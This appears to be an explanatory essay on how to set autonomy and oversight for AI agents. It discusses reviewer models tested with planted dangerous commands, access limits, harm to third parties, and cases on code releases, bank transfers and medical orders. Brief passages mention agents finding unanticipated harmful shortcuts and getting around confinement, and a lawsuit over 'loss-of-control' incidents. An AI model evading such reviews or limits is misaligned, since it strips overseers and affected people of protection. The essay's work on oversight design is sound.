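People can check a reviewer without rereading everything it has read. They can insert commands they know to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and examine a random sample of the reviewer's decisions. Even with this oversight, using a reviewer takes people far less time than approving every action themselves. But planted commands test only for dangers people have thought of, and a more capable agent may find harmful shortcuts they did not anticipate.

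Limits on access depend less on anyone's judgement. An agent that does not have the password to a payroll system cannot alter the payroll by mistake, even if its reasoning is persuasive or its reviewer is careless. These limits also need testing as agents improve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents getting around attempts to confine them.

The forms of oversight also depend on one another. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argues that the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust systems doing longer and more autonomous work. A company that replaces approval prompts with good monitoring gets evidence it can later use to decide whether to widen the agent's autonomy again, but without that monitoring it learns little about whether removing the prompts was justified.

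### Harm to people who did not choose the level

A level of autonomy can be prudent for the user but unsafe for other people. Whether a review prevents enough harm to justify its burden therefore depends on whose harm is counted.

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles customers' accounts. One action in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer would catch half of those. Each harmful action costs the shop $1,000 and its customers $9,000, for example through fraud after their details leak. On average, a review saves the shop 50 cents (0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000) and its customers $4.50. If each review costs the shop $2, the shop saves money by skipping it, even though the review would save customers more than it costs.

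The customers usually have no say in this. They may not know that the shop uses an agent, and they cannot turn on its approval prompts. An agent can also affect people who are not customers. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, an agent with access to its user's phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details about the people on the other end of the calls. Those people, unlike the user who set up the agent, never accepted that risk.

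Outages can spread harm even more widely. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found software flaws had caused recent outages. People who could not reach their money had no part in deciding how quickly to install the fixes.

Lawsuits can address some of this harm afterwards. Linford's newsletter also reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over 80 "loss-of-control" incidents. But compensation works badly when the harm is a death or a loss of privacy, or when each victim loses too little to sue. For such harms, somebody other than the user needs to set a minimum level of oversight in advance, which the user could add to.

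More human control does not always benefit people who are affected by an AI system but do not use it. If a hospital's diagnostic agent is right far more often than the doctor using it, patients are better off when the doctor seldom overrules it. Bank customers also benefit from less human control when an agent could fix a security flaw before criminals exploit it. A minimum level of oversight should therefore require checks that reduce harm to these people, which may not include human approval.

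### A code change, a bank transfer and a medical order

The four approaches give different advice in different kinds of work.

| Approach | Code change | Bank transfer | Medical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence earns autonomy | Accept the agent's code once it passes the tests | Let the agent pay bills if it makes fewer errors than staff | Let the agent order whatever it chooses better than doctors |
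| Higher stakes need more oversight | An engineer approves each release to customers | A person approves large payments and new payees | A doctor approves each treatment |
| Autonomy follows trust | Widen access after a good record on the same software | Raise the limit after tests that include forged invoices | Wait for trials with real patients |
| Oversight changes form | Release gradually and undo the change if errors rise | Set a daily limit and a list of approved payees | Check doses and allergies automatically |

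Software development is the easiest case for autonomy, at least until the code is released. Zheng and colleagues classify saving a code change to a project's version history as reversible, unlike sending control commands to a chemical plant. An agent working on a separate copy can write, test and discard code without affecting anyone. After a change reaches customers, engineers can still restore the old version, but they can't undo the effects of an outage, such as a customer missing a payment.

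If the change repairs a security flaw, waiting is also dangerous because attackers may find the flaw first. Requiring approval from an engineer who has no time to read the change would add to the delay and catch few mistakes. Releasing the fix to 1% of customers, and undoing it automatically if errors increase, would probably protect people better. The outages Linford describes suggest that testing and installing fixes can be harder than finding flaws, so an agent's skill at finding flaws should not determine how fast it may release fixes.

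An agent's competence matters less in deciding whether a person should approve its bank transfers, because people can check payments well. Suppose a company's agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent may process invoices more accurately than any clerk, but the email could be fraudulent. A clerk can phone the supplier on a number the company already has and get evidence that the agent may lack. Human approval is therefore useful when a payee is new or its details have changed, but adds little to a routine monthly rent payment.

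A daily limit caps the loss when neither the agent nor the clerk recognises a problem. With a $5,000 limit, a criminal who takes over the agent cannot empty the account in one night. A company whose agent moves the company's own money can reasonably choose a higher limit and accept the risk. A bank whose agent moves customers' money has less right to do so, because the customers would bear the loss until somebody repaid them.

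The medical order is the hardest case because competence is a strong argument for autonomy and the stakes are a strong argument for oversight. Microsoft's results suggest that an agent might choose better than many doctors. But the patients were simulated, so unnecessary tests hurt nobody, and the results measure diagnosis rather than treatment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis for a physician to review from one that administers treatment through connected devices. Even if the two systems reason equally well, the second can harm a patient before anyone notices its mistake.

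When approving the agent's orders, the doctor should concentrate on what they are likely to know better than the agent. A doctor at the bedside may learn, before anyone has recorded it, that the patient reacted badly to a drug years ago or stopped taking their tablets last week. That is a good reason to stop an order. A vague feeling that the diagnosis is unusual is a weaker reason if the agent is right about unusual diagnoses more often than the doctor. An automatic check can catch a tenfold dosing error without relying on the doctor or the agent.

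The hospital could also give the agent more autonomy for some orders than for others. A routine blood test carries little risk, so the agent could order it alone and save the patient several hours. A doctor should still approve any drug that can stop someone's breathing. A trial could compare patients' results when doctors decide alone, when they approve the agent's orders, and when they step in only after an alert. If approval led to worse results than alerts, the hospital would have a reason to stop requiring approval for the kinds of order in the trial.
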